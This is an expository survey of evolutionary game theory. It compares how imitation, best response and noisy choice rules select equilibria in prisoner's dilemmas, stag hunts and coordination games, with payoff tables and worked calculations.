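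In the same prisoner's dilemma, when cooperators are rare, a defector who follows Loginov's imitation rule would copy a cooperator only after meeting one who has just met another cooperator, which has a probability of about x². An agent who tests cooperation personally needs to meet only one cooperator. Both kinds of agent mistake the benefit of having a cooperative partner for evidence that cooperation is a good strategy, but agents who test make this mistake often enough to keep cooperation going.

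Dominated strategies can also survive when agents test too few strategies. Sandholm and colleagues give an example in which strategy 1 always pays 1, strategy 2 always pays 2, and strategy 3 pays 2 except against itself, where it pays nothing. Strategy 1 can never do better than strategy 2 in a test. But if agents test only their current strategy and one other, and break ties at random, about 5% of the population plays strategy 1 at the rest point, because some agents compare it only with strategy 3, in a match where strategy 3 pays nothing.

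Arigapudi and colleagues compare their predictions with Friederike Mengel's survey of 29 laboratory sessions in which strangers played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. On average, 37% cooperated. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not depend on g. The model with two or three trials fits this pattern better than theories based on random errors or concern for others do, but it fits the level of cooperation less well. It predicts between 24% and 33% cooperation when l is below 1/(k − 1) and none when l is above that value. The median l was 1, so with three trials the model predicts that everyone defects in at least half of the sessions.

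## Which equilibrium is reached with three or more strategies

In some games with three strategies and two strict equilibria, the rule for changing strategy makes little difference to which equilibrium is reached. Golman and Page illustrate this with a game from Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl's experiments on equilibrium selection. Each row shows what a strategy earns against each of the three strategies an opponent might play.

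| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Strategy 2 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| Strategy 3 | 70 | 25 | 35 |

The strict equilibria are the states where everyone plays strategy 2, which pays 70, and where everyone plays strategy 3, which pays 35. Strategy 1 is not an equilibrium, because strategy 3 earns more against it, but it is the best reply in 56% of all states. The only other Nash equilibrium is an unstable mixture of 25% strategy 1 and 75% strategy 2. (Golman and Page give a mixture of strategies 2 and 3 instead, but at that state strategy 1 earns 37.5 and the other two earn 32.5.)

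If strategy 1 is the best reply at the start, best responders move toward it until strategy 3 becomes the best reply, and then go all the way to strategy 3. By the improvement principle, strategy 2 can't become a better reply than strategy 1 while they move toward strategy 1, because strategy 2 earns 30 against strategy 1 and strategy 1 earns 60 against itself. Best responders therefore reach strategy 2 only if it is the best reply from the start, which requires x₂ to be above x₁ + 1/2. The border of strategy 2's basin is a straight line because payoffs are linear in the shares.

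Under the replicator dynamic, a population that starts exactly on the border between two basins of attraction moves along it to the unstable mixture, and one that starts slightly to either side ends up at a strict equilibrium. The border is curved because it is a path of the dynamic, and these paths curve as each strategy's growth rate changes with the shares.

Shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 lie between the two borders. The payoffs there are 48, 46 and 33.5, and the average is 41.2. Best responders all switch to strategy 1, although strategy 2's payoff is almost as high. When the shares reach 0.63, 0.20 and 0.16, strategy 3's payoff equals strategy 1's, and best responders start switching to strategy 3 instead. Under imitation, strategy 2 also grows, because its payoff is above average. It has five times as many players as strategy 1, so its share rises faster, and it soon becomes the best reply.

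Best responders reach strategy 2 from 12.5% of starting states, and imitators reach it from about 20%. The two rules lead to different outcomes only from starting states between the borders, which are about 7% of the total.

### A game in which the rules almost never agree

Golman and Page then construct a class of three-strategy games in which the region of disagreement can cover nearly the whole triangle. The payoffs depend on a number N greater than 1.

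| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | −N | −1/N |
| Strategy 2 | 2 − N³ | 2 | 2 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are two strict equilibria. Either everyone plays strategy 1 and earns 1, or everyone plays strategy 2 and earns 2. Strategy 3 always earns 0. Everyone playing it is not an equilibrium, because a player who switched to strategy 2 would earn 2. But strategy 2 loses 123 against strategy 1 when N is 5.

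Take N = 5 and start with equal shares. The average payoff is −13.7.

| | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | −1.4 | −39.7 | 0 |
| Growth relative to share, best response | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Growth relative to share, replicator | +12.3 | −26.0 | +13.7 |

Best responders all move to strategy 3 at first, so strategies 1 and 2 shrink at the same percentage rate. The payoff to strategy 2 is 2 − 125x₁, which rises as strategy 1 becomes rarer. After about 3 units of time, strategies 1 and 2 are each down to 1.6%, and the payoff to strategy 2 has reached zero, the same as strategy 3's. The payoff to strategy 1 is still −0.26, mostly because it loses 0.2 against strategy 3, which nearly everyone now plays. From then on strategy 2 is the best reply, and since it is a strict equilibrium, the population converges to it.

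Under the replicator dynamic, strategy 1 grows from the start because its payoff, though negative, is well above the average, which includes strategy 2's huge losses. Strategy 2 collapses, and by the time its share has fallen to about 7%, strategy 1 has a positive payoff and is the best reply. The population then converges to strategy 1.

### Why the overlap vanishes

The proof that the two rules almost never agree when N is large uses the payoffs at a general state:

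π₁ = x₁ − Nx₂ − x₃/N, π₂ = 2 − N³x₁, π₃ = 0.

Under best response, if N is above 2 and x₁ and x₂ both start above 1/N, then Nx₂ is above 1, so π₁ is negative, and N³x₁ is above N², so π₂ is also negative. Strategy 3 is therefore the best reply. As agents switch to it, x₁ and x₂ shrink in proportion, so x₁ stays below Nx₂ and π₁ stays negative. Strategy 3 remains the best reply until x₁ falls to 2/N³, when strategy 2 replaces it. After that, x₁ keeps falling and x₂ rises, so strategy 2 remains the best reply.

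For the replicator dynamic, the growth rate of strategy 1 is its payoff minus the average:

π₁ − π̄ = (1 − x₁)(x₁ − x₃/N) + x₂[N³x₁ − 2 − N(1 − x₁)].

Suppose again that N is above 2 and x₁ is above 1/N. The first term is then positive while other strategies are in use, since x₃/N can't exceed 1/N. The second term can't be negative, because in the square brackets N³x₁ is above N², which is larger than N + 2. Strategy 1 therefore grows until everyone plays it. The population can't stop earlier, because strategy 1's share is below 1/N at every other rest point.

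The states that fail these conditions lie in strips along the sides of the triangle, and the strips get narrower as N grows. The overlap can also be bounded. Best responders reach strategy 1 only when it is the best reply at the start, which is true in N/(N + 1)² of all states. Imitators reach it from at least (1 − 1/N)² of them.

| N | Best responders reach strategy 1 | Imitators reach strategy 1 | Both rules reach the same equilibrium |
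|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | at least 64% | at most 50% |
| 10 | 8% | at least 81% | at most 27% |
| 100 | 1% | at least 98% | at most 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | at least 99.8% | at most 0.3% |

At N = 5 the limit is loose. Following the replicator border numerically gives an overlap of about a third of the triangle.

According to Castro, the border between the two basins under best response is the line where strategies 1 and 3 have equal payoffs. Under the replicator dynamic, it is a curve joining two rest points, one mixing strategies 1 and 2 and the other mixing strategies 1 and 3. The best-response border moves toward the side of the triangle where nobody plays strategy 2, and the replicator border moves toward the side where nobody plays strategy 1. Unlike Golman and Page's game, Castro's examples with a larger overlap have an equilibrium that uses all three strategies. Both borders pass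 through it, which keeps them from moving so far apart.

### Strategies that look good at first

In this game with N = 100, one of the equilibrium strategies, 1 or 2, is the best reply in about 1% of initial states, and strategy 3 is the best reply in the rest. Golman and Page call a strategy "never an initial best response" if the fraction of states in which it is the best reply goes to zero along a sequence of games.

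They prove that if a pure equilibrium is uniformly evolutionarily stable, the overlap between its basins under the two rules can shrink to zero only if its strategy has this property. Uniform stability means that the strategy earns more than the population average within a neighbourhood of the equilibrium that is the same for every game in the sequence.

The proof uses states near the corner of the state space where everyone plays the equilibrium strategy. Because payoffs are linear in the shares, the region where this strategy is the best reply is convex, and it includes the corner. If the region does not shrink to zero size, a part of positive size lies within the fixed neighbourhood. Best responders who start in that part go straight to the equilibrium. Imitators who start close enough to the corner also reach it, because the strategy earns more than average and its share keeps rising.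 The two basins therefore overlap.

Golman and Page first stated the theorem for all strict equilibria and then corrected it in an erratum. A family of games from Castro shows why uniform stability is needed:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −3 − 1/n |
| Strategy 2 | −2 − 1/n | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1/n | 3 | 0 |

Everyone playing strategy 1 is a strict equilibrium for every n, but strategy 3 earns only 1/n less against strategy 1 than strategy 1 earns against itself. For large n, strategy 1 is the best reply in about 48% of states, and best responders reach it from all of them, while imitators almost never reach it. In a population that consists almost entirely of strategy 1, strategy 3 grows as soon as its share exceeds 1/(3n + 2), because strategy 1 does badly against strategy 3. The overlap vanishes even though strategy 1 is often the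 initial best reply. This would contradict the theorem as first stated, but not the corrected version, because the neighbourhood in which strategy 1 is safe shrinks as n grows.

In Golman and Page's game, agents first switch to strategy 3 and later leave it. Strategy 3 is the best reply at first because strategies 1 and 2 lower each other's payoffs, but it stops being the best reply when few agents play strategy 1. Until then, small differences between the rules accumulate. Best responders abandon strategies 1 and 2 at the same percentage rate, which preserves the ratio between them, while imitators abandon strategy 2 and keep strategy 1. When strategy 3 stops being the best reply, the two populations have different mixes of strategies and therefore different best replies.

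This suggests how to build other examples, and Golman and Page give sufficient conditions for three strategies. Subtracting a suitable constant from each column sets all of strategy 3's payoffs to zero. The payoff against strategy 3 must then be positive for strategy 2 and zero or slightly negative for strategy 1, so that strategy 2 replaces the temporary best reply. The loss of strategy 1 against strategy 2 must grow without limit, which keeps best responders away from strategy 1. The loss of strategy 2 against strategy 1 must grow even faster, which lowers the average payoff enough for strategy 1 to grow under imitation.

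The result does not depend on the exact replicator and best-response formulas. Golman and Page extend it from the replicator dynamic to every dynamic in which strategies in use grow whenever they have above-average payoffs, provided that the dynamic stays at any Nash equilibrium it reaches and can settle nowhere else. They also extend it from best response to "threshold" dynamics, in which agents leave all strategies whose payoffs are at or below some percentile of the payoffs in the population. These strategies must shrink at the same percentage rate, and no other strategy may shrink faster. Best response is the special case in which the threshold is the hundredth percentile, so agents leave every strategy except the best reply.

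Near-total disagreement requires extreme payoffs. At N = 100, strategy 2 earns 2 against itself and loses 999,998 against strategy 1. Golman and Page concede that the games in this class may all be unlikely to arise in the real world. But substantial disagreement occurs with much less extreme payoffs. At N = 5, the rules lead to different equilibria from starting points covering about two thirds of the triangle.

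### A stag hunt with predators

A fourth strategy allows an example with a more natural interpretation. Golman and Page add two strategies, predator and prey, to a stag hunt. The safe choice always yields 2, while cooperation yields N + 1 with another cooperator and 1 with anyone else. Predators gain N² when they meet prey, prey lose N² when they meet a predator, and both get nothing otherwise. One can think of prey as people who try to cooperate in a way that leaves them open to exploitation.

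The safe choice strictly dominates being prey, and without prey it also dominates being a predator. The two strict equilibria are therefore those of the ordinary stag hunt, where everyone plays safe or everyone cooperates. With only these two strategies, both rules would lead to cooperation whenever more than 1/N of the population cooperated at the start.

With N = 10 and a quarter of the population playing each strategy, the payoffs are as follows.

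| | Safe | Cooperate | Predator | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 3.5 | 25 | −25 |
| Growth relative to share, best response | −1 | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Growth relative to share, replicator | +0.6 | +2.1 | +23.6 | −26.4 |

Best responders first become predators. They abandon cooperation as quickly as they abandon being prey, although cooperation is the second-best strategy. After about 2.5 units of time, 94% of the population are predators and each of the other groups is down to 2%. With so few prey left, predators earn only 2, the same as the safe choice. Cooperation earns 1.2 because there are few cooperators to meet. Best responders therefore switch to the safe choice and stay there, although each would earn 11 if they all cooperated.

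Under the replicator dynamic, predators gain exactly as much in total as prey lose, so their payoffs cancel out of the average. The growth rate of cooperation is then

(1 + Nx₂)(1 − x₂) − 2x₁,

where x₁ is the share playing safe and x₂ is the share of cooperators. If x₂ is at least 1/N, the first factor is at least 2. Since 1 − x₂ can't be smaller than x₁, the whole expression can't be negative, and cooperation never loses ground. Predators spread at first, but only by replacing their prey, because the combined share of the two groups falls from the start. Once the prey are nearly gone, predators earn almost nothing, while cooperation is still common enough to be the best choice.

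As N grows, almost every starting state leads to the safe outcome under best response and to cooperation under the replicator dynamic. At N = 100, best responders end up playing safe from at least 94% of starting states, while imitators end up cooperating from at least 97%. A strategy that no sensible agent would keep can therefore determine the outcome before it disappears. Prey make predation attractive, and predation draws best responders away from cooperation for so long that cooperation dies out.

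*Individual and cultural learning in stag hunt games with multiple actions* (Golman and Page, 2010), a companion study, generalises this example. Agents can play safe or choose among many actions that might support cooperation. Some of these work, and a predatory action can undermine the others. Golman and Page compare cultural learning, in which successful behaviour spreads through the population, with belief-based individual learning. Both have the same stable equilibria, but the efficient ones have much larger basins of attraction under cultural learning. As the stakes grow without limit, cultural learning always leads to an efficient equilibrium and belief-based learning never does.

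### Neither rule is reliably efficient

In the three-strategy game, best responders reach the equilibrium with a payoff of 2, and imitators reach the one with a payoff of 1. These stag hunts, by contrast, seem to favour imitation.

The path a population takes doesn't depend on which equilibrium has the higher payoff. Suppose that everyone who meets a player of strategy 1 receives an extra 2, whatever they play themselves. Every strategy's payoff then rises by 2x₁, so the differences between payoffs stay the same. The best reply doesn't change, and neither does the replicator dynamic, because the average payoff rises by the same amount. Both populations therefore follow the same paths as before. But when everyone plays strategy 1, each player now receives 3 instead of 1, so imitators reach the better equilibrium and best responders reach the worse one.

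The same method works in the stag hunt with predators. If everyone who meets a cooperator loses N, universal cooperation gives each person 1 and universal safety still gives 2, so the replicator dynamic leads to the worse outcome. But cooperators then harm the people they meet, so the game is no longer much like a stag hunt. Imitation may still do well in games where cooperation benefits the people who join in, but that is a property of those games rather than of imitation. Best response and the replicator dynamic depend only on payoff differences between strategies at the current state, and these differences don't indicate how much everyone would get at a distant equilibrium.

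### Copying the best strategy

In these games, people who copy can reach the same equilibrium as people who calculate. *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) analyses a copying rule for which this is true. A revising agent looks at one randomly chosen member of the population and copies that person's strategy only if it is currently the best reply. This is a version of imitate-the-best in which agents judge a strategy by its average payoff, not by the result of a single match.

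If b is the best reply, an agent meets someone who plays it with probability x_b, so agents using any other strategy switch to b at the rate x_b. The mean dynamic is

ẋ = x_b(BR(x) − x).

This is the best-response equation multiplied by x_b. As long as every strategy is in use, the population follows the same path as it would under best response, but more slowly. In the three-strategy game with N = 5 and equal starting shares, best responders take about 7.6 units of time to bring strategy 2 to 99%, while agents who imitate the best take about 12.8. Much of the delay comes after the population turns towards strategy 2, when only 1.6% play it and there are few people to copy. If nobody played it, the population would stop moving.

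Golman compares this rule with a scaled version of imitation of success, which gives the replicator dynamic apart from a change in the speed of time. The agent again looks at one random person, but now copies them with probability

(πⱼ − π_min)/(π_max − π_min),

where πⱼ is the payoff to that person's strategy and π_min and π_max are the lowest and highest payoffs available. At the equal-shares start, an agent who sees strategy 1 copies it with probability 0.96, because −1.4 is close to the top of a range that runs from −39.7 to 0. Under imitate-the-best, the probability is zero. In both cases people copy one another, yet one population ends up at strategy 1 and the other at strategy 2.

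The pairwise comparison rule from the example of the slightly worse twin provides the reverse test, because its agents can switch to a strategy without seeing it in use. When the strategies start with equal shares and N = 5, players of strategy 2 leave for strategies 1 and 3 in nearly equal numbers, because both are far better than strategy 2. Strategy 1's payoff soon becomes positive, and everyone moves to it.

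| | Agents copy others | Agents evaluate strategies directly |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best reply attracts agents | Imitate-the-best: strategy 2 | Best response: strategy 2 |
| Second-best strategies also attract agents | Replicator dynamic: strategy 1 | Pairwise comparison: strategy 1 |

The outcome in this game depends on whether second-best strategies can spread, not on whether agents imitate others. This also explains the outcome of the stag hunt with predators. Cooperation is the second-best strategy at the start, and it survives only if some agents adopt it while predation still has a higher payoff.

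## Coordination games with rare mistakes

In the games so far, the outcome depended on where the population started. If agents make occasional mistakes, the influence of the starting point eventually fades. A rule selects an equilibrium if a population that follows the rule spends nearly all its time there when mistakes are very rare. Different rules can select different equilibria even in two-strategy games, where best response and the replicator dynamic have the same basins of attraction.

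### Counting mistakes

In one version of the stag hunt, hunting hare always yields 2, while hunting stag yields 3 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. All-stag is payoff-dominant, but all-hare is risk-dominant, because stag has the higher expected payoff only if x, the share of stag hunters, is above two thirds.

Suppose ten agents play this game. In each period, they all intend to use the strategy that has the higher payoff given the shares in the previous period, but each uses the other strategy by mistake with probability 0.01. If they all intend to hunt hare, stag gets the higher payoff only when at least seven of them hunt stag by mistake in the same period. If they all intend to hunt stag, four mistakes are enough to give hare the higher payoff.

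Four or more mistakes coincide about once in 500,000 periods, and seven or more about once in 860 billion. So over the long run, the group intends to hunt stag in only about one period in 1.7 million. If mistakes were ten times rarer, that share would be about a thousand times smaller, because leaving all-hare takes three more mistakes than leaving all-stag. As the rate of mistakes goes to zero, all-hare is the only stochastically stable state.

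With N agents and a threshold share of x*, leaving the equilibrium below the threshold takes about x*N mistakes, and leaving the one above it takes about (1 − x*)N. The equilibrium with the larger basin is therefore harder to leave, and in a two-strategy game it is the risk-dominant one. Mailath and colleagues proved that rare mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-strategy coordination games.

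Their result assumes only that the strategy with the higher payoff gains users, so it covers both best responders and imitators who always copy the strategy with the higher average payoff. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008), in *Monotone Imitation Dynamics in Large Populations*, point out that this is a strong assumption, because without mistakes the population can never move toward the worse strategy. Imitators can't revive an unused strategy by themselves, but mistakes can reintroduce it. The threshold is the same under both rules, so crossing it takes the same number of mistakes.

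Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, reached a similar conclusion with agents who know less. In each period, a few agents drawn from a large population play the game, and each chooses a best reply to a sample of what others did in the past. If an agent in the stag hunt looks at ten past choices, seven mistaken stag hunts are enough to make it hunt stag, and four mistaken hare hunts are enough to make it hunt hare. The mistakes don't have to happen at the same time, as long as they are all recent enough to be sampled. In two-strategy games, the stochastically stable conventions are essentially the risk-dominant ones, but Young found that this is not true in general.

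### A lucky pair

In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) model agents who meet in random pairs and copy the strategy whose users actually earned more. These agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

Suppose that the ten hunters form five random pairs in each period. All intend to hunt hare, but two hunt stag by mistake. These two are paired with each other with probability 1/9. Each then earns 3 while everybody else earns 2, so the whole group switches to stag. At a mistake rate of 0.01, this switch happens roughly once in 2,000 periods, compared with once in 860 billion when agents judge strategies by the shares.

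Leaving all-stag takes more mistakes. Suppose that k agents hunt hare by mistake and, in the worst case for stag, each of them meets a stag hunter. Of the N − k stag hunters, k then earn nothing and the rest earn 3, so their average is

3(N − 2k)/(N − k).

This is below 2 only if k is more than a quarter of N, which takes three mistakes with ten agents and 26 with a hundred. Two mistakes are enough in the other direction, however large the population is, if the two stag hunters meet. Among a hundred agents, they meet with probability 1/99. That probability stays the same as mistakes become rarer, so in the limit only the number of mistakes matters.

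Neither copying nor random pairing produces this result alone. Imitators who compare average payoffs against the whole population select the risk-dominant equilibrium. Under random pairing, a best responder who knows that two of ten agents hunt stag expects to earn 0.6 from hunting stag, regardless of what those two earned.

| | Each agent meets everyone | Each agent meets one random partner |
|---|---|---|
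| Best response to the shares | Risk-dominant | Risk-dominant |
| Copying the strategy that earned more | Risk-dominant | Payoff-dominant |

Robson and Vega-Redondo's result holds for any fixed number of rounds between revisions, even though luck should matter less when agents meet many partners before they revise. With twenty rounds, the two mistaken stag hunters have to meet each other at least fourteen times to average more than 2. In a group of ten, the probability of this is about one in a billion, but it does not depend on the mistake rate. If mistakes are rare enough, two mistakes followed by this coincidence are therefore more likely than seven mistakes.

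Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, show that the conflict with the earlier result comes from the order of two limits. For a fixed mistake rate and almost any payoffs, long-run behaviour approaches that of the model without matching luck as the number of rounds grows. Robson and Vega-Redondo instead let the mistake rate go to zero while holding the number of rounds fixed. Their prediction is therefore most relevant to people who see only a few results before revising their strategies and who all quickly copy whatever did best.

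The order of these limits matters only under some copying rules. Ellison and colleagues give a sufficient condition for matching luck to become negligible whichever limit is taken first, and the Moran process from biology satisfies it. In that process, strategies reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, so the worse strategy sometimes spreads even when luck doesn't affect payoffs.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

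In the mistake-counting models, an agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one. Sandholm, in *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability*, compares this assumption with two versions of best response in which costly mistakes are rarer. An agent switches to a strategy that pays d less than the current one with a probability of roughly

exp(−c(d)/η),

where η is the noise level. For uniform mistakes, c(d) is 1 whatever the loss. For logit choice it is d. For probit choice, in which agents add normally distributed errors to the payoffs they compare, it is d²/4.

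To leave an equilibrium, a population has to move against the payoff difference until it reaches the threshold, and the costs of all these steps add up. Let g(x) be the payoff to stag minus the payoff to hare. In a large population with little noise, the selected equilibrium depends on the sign of

∫₀¹ sign(g(x)) c(|g(x)|) dx.

If the integral is positive, all-stag is harder to leave and the population spends nearly all its time there. If it is negative, the same is true of all-hare. In the stag hunt above, g(x) is 3x − 2, and the integral is −0.33 for uniform mistakes, −0.50 for logit and −0.19 for probit, so the population spends nearly all its time at all-hare under all three rules.

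Sandholm proves that all noisy best-response rules of this kind select the risk-dominant equilibrium when payoffs are linear in the shares, as they are under random pairing. The payoff difference is then a straight line, so the strategy with the larger basin also has the larger maximum advantage and does better however one weighs the size of a loss.

The agreement can fail when payoffs are not linear. In another example from Sandholm, hunting hare has a payoff of 2 and hunting stag has a payoff of sx², as when three hunters must cooperate to catch a stag worth s.

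| Value of s | Share of stag hunters at the threshold | Uniform mistakes | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | hare | hare | hare |
| 5.75 | 59% | hare | hare | stag |
| 7 | 53% | hare | stag | stag |
| 8.5 | 49% | stag | stag | stag |

When s is 7, hare has the higher payoff in 53% of states, but never by more than 2. Stag has the higher payoff in only 47% of states, but its advantage reaches 5 when everybody hunts stag. Under uniform mistakes, only the number of states matters, which favours hare. Under logit and probit, the size of the advantage also matters, which favours stag. Sandholm shows that an equilibrium is stochastically stable under all such rules if and only if, for every amount a, its strategy is ahead by more than a in at least as many states as the other strategy is. Neither strategy meets this condition when s is 7, so predicting the outcome requires knowing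 not only that people best respond but also how the probability of a mistake varies with the payoff lost, which has to be found by experiment.

Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, study noisy best responders who value an uncertain payoff R at

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

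where E stands for the expected value. Agents with a positive β like risk, those with a negative β dislike it, and as β approaches zero the value approaches the ordinary average. In one of their games, the first strategy pays 4 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second pays 3 against itself and 2 against the first. The first is payoff-dominant and the second is risk-dominant, with the threshold at 60%.

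Mohammadi and colleagues prove that such games have a single cutoff for β. Above it, agents select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, and below it they select the one whose strategy has the better worst case. In this game, the cutoff is about 0.28 under uniform mistakes. An agent with this β who faces an even mix of opponents values the gamble between 4 and 0 at 2.54, although its average is 2. The agent values the gamble between 2 and 3 equally, so the threshold is now at one half. Under logit choice, the cutoff is about 0.42. Between these cutoffs, the two rules can select different equilibria because the risk-adjusted payoffs are no longer linear in the shares.

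If one strategy does better both when the two players match and when they don't, its equilibrium is stochastically stable whatever the agents' attitude to risk. Mohammadi and colleagues also extend part of the result to games with more strategies. They show that, without copying, a population can select a payoff-dominant equilibrium that is not risk-dominant, as long as its members like risk enough.

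### Two ways to copy, two outcomes

Imitation of success and imitation driven by dissatisfaction both have the replicator dynamic as their mean dynamic, so in a large population they behave almost identically over any fixed stretch of time. Sandholm shows that they can still select opposite equilibria in the very long run. He uses the stag hunt in which the safe choice has a payoff of 2 and the risky one has a payoff of 1 + 2x. He adds one agent who always plays safe and one who always takes the risk, so that there is always someone to copy.

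Let r₀₁ be the probability that an agent playing safe copies a risk-taker after meeting one, and r₁₀ the probability that a risk-taker copies someone playing safe. In a large population, the selected equilibrium depends on the sign of

J = ∫₀¹ log(r₀₁/r₁₀) dx.

Imitation of success with a lower bound of 0 makes the copying probability proportional to the other person's payoff, so

J = ∫₀¹ log((1 + 2x)/2) dx = (3/2) log 3 − 1 − log 2 ≈ −0.045.

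Dissatisfaction with an upper bound of 4 makes it proportional to the gap between 4 and the agent's own payoff. The gap is 2 for an agent playing safe and 3 − 2x for a risk-taker, so

J = ∫₀¹ log(2/(3 − 2x)) dx = log 2 + 1 − (3/2) log 3 ≈ +0.045.

Agents who imitate success therefore select the safe equilibrium, while dissatisfied agents select the risky one, where everyone earns more. The long-run odds in favour of the selected equilibrium grow roughly as e^(0.045N), which is about 90 for a hundred agents and 4 × 10¹⁹ for a thousand.

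The replicator dynamic depends on the difference between r₀₁ and r₁₀, but the long-run odds depend on their ratio. The table gives the number of moves toward the higher payoff for each move away from it.

| | 25% risk-takers | 75% risk-takers |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to the risky choice | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Imitation of success | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Dissatisfaction | 1.25 | 1.33 |

In both states, the two payoffs differ by 0.5. Under imitation of success, a population near the safe equilibrium is less likely to move away from it than a population near the risky equilibrium is to move away from that one. Under dissatisfaction, the reverse is true.

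Neither equilibrium is risk-dominant in this game, but the rules still select different equilibria when the payoffs change slightly. If the safe choice has a payoff of 2.05, the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant, and all the noisy best-response rules above select it, while dissatisfied imitators with the same upper bound still select the risky one. If the safe choice has a payoff of 1.95, the risky equilibrium is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant, but agents who imitate success select the safe one.

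Both exceptions depend on the bounds. With an upper bound of 100 instead of 4, agents are almost equally dissatisfied with all payoffs, and the integral for the original game falls from 0.045 to about 0.00002. Even a tiny advantage in risk dominance then determines the outcome.

Pairwise proportional imitation also gives the replicator dynamic, but its agents never copy someone who is doing worse. If they compare average payoffs, only mistakes can move the population toward the strategy with the lower average payoff. Mistake counting then applies and favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. The replicator dynamic alone is therefore not enough to predict which equilibrium rare mistakes will select.

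### Muddling and waiting

Binmore and Samuelson had already found that copying can favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Their agents, called muddlers, give up a strategy when its payoff plus a random shock falls below an aspiration level, and then copy someone at random, with a small chance of a mistake. A muddler gives up strategies X and Y with probabilities q_X and q_Y, which depend on the population state. The population selects X when log q_Y has a higher average over all states than log q_X.

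If the logarithm of the shock's cumulative distribution function is concave, muddlers always select an equilibrium that is both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant. When the two criteria conflict, they sometimes select the payoff-dominant equilibrium. In one example, muddlers who play X give it up with probability 0 against X and 0.75 against Y, while those who play Y give it up with probability 0.25 against X and 0.5 against Y. Against an even mix of opponents, muddlers give up either strategy with an average probability of 0.375, so neither is risk-dominant. But they almost never give up X when nearly everybody plays it, and the odds in favour of the equilibrium where everyone plays X grow as (4/3)ᴺ.

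Binmore and Samuelson attribute the difference from mistake counting to how a population leaves an equilibrium. When mistakes are uniform and all agents revise at once, the population jumps over the whole basin of attraction, so only the size of the basin matters. Muddlers have to "swim upstream" one agent at a time, so the strength of the pull back toward the equilibrium matters as well.

When mistakes are rare, a population also changes conventions much faster through noise in the agents' own decisions (muddling) than through many mistakes at once (mistake counting). A single mistake brings the missing strategy back, and the noise can then carry the population across the threshold. In Binmore and Samuelson's example with 100 agents, a mistake rate of 0.001 and a basin that takes 33 mistakes to leave, the expected wait is about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods with mistake counting and about 300,000 with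 muddling. The first wait is too long for the prediction to be relevant to any real population of that size, although agents who interact only with neighbours can also change conventions much faster. With muddling, the population still has to move against the direction in which the agents' choices tend to take it, so the wait also becomes very long in large populations.

### When a strategy dies out by chance

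Stochastic stability involves two limits, one as mistakes become rare and the other as the population becomes large. Binmore and Samuelson prove that in a game with two strict equilibria, the order of these limits doesn't affect which equilibrium muddlers select. The order does matter in games whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as hawk-dove.

In Sandholm's hawk-dove example, one strategy has a payoff of 1 + x and the other has a payoff of 3 − 2x, where x is the share of the population playing the second. The payoffs are equal when two thirds play the second strategy, and the replicator dynamic leads there from any mixed state. If agents imitate success, a large population with a small mistake rate stays close to that mixture. But if the population size is fixed and mistakes become increasingly rare, the population comes to spend nearly all its time in states where everyone plays the same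 strategy, although these states are not Nash equilibria.

Imitators sometimes copy the worse strategy, so one of the strategies occasionally dies out by chance. It then returns only when an agent adopts it by mistake. The chance of extinction doesn't depend on the mistake rate, but the wait for the strategy's return grows longer as mistakes become rarer. In Sandholm's calculations for 100 agents, the population is close to the mixture at a mistake rate of 0.1 and concentrated on a uniform state at a rate of one in ten million.

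Binmore and Samuelson consider the large-population limit more useful here, because accidental extinction plays no part in it. Sandholm's committed agents are another solution, because they keep both strategies in use, so the two orders of limits give the same result. Noisy best responders in two-strategy games don't need committed agents, because they can adopt a strategy that nobody uses. Sandholm proves that the order of limits doesn't change the outcome for them.

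### Three strategies

With more than two equilibria, comparing two numbers of mistakes is no longer enough. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, introduced a method that often shows which equilibrium rare mistakes select without a full analysis of the routes between equilibria. The radius of an equilibrium is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the smallest number that can bring the population into that basin from whichever other equilibrium requires the most. As *Symbiosis emergence and abandonment in nature* (2025) summarises Ellison's result, rare mistakes select an equilibrium if its radius is larger than its coradius.

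Consider a game in which all three strategies are strict equilibria:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Strategy 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Strategy 3 has the highest-paying equilibrium and would be risk-dominant against either of the others in a two-strategy game. In a population of 100 best responders who all play strategy 3, strategy 2 becomes the best reply after 61 mistaken switches to strategy 2, but also after only 34 mistaken switches to strategy 1. Strategy 3 earns nothing against strategy 1, so those 34 switches lower its payoff to 5.94, while strategy 2 still earns 6.

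Moving from strategy 1 to strategy 2 takes only 12 mistakes, so the coradius of equilibrium 2 is 34. Its radius is 41, the number of mistaken switches to strategy 3 needed to make strategy 3 the best reply. Because the radius is larger than the coradius, rare mistakes select equilibrium 2. This illustrates Young's point that stochastic stability and risk dominance can differ when there are more than two strategies.

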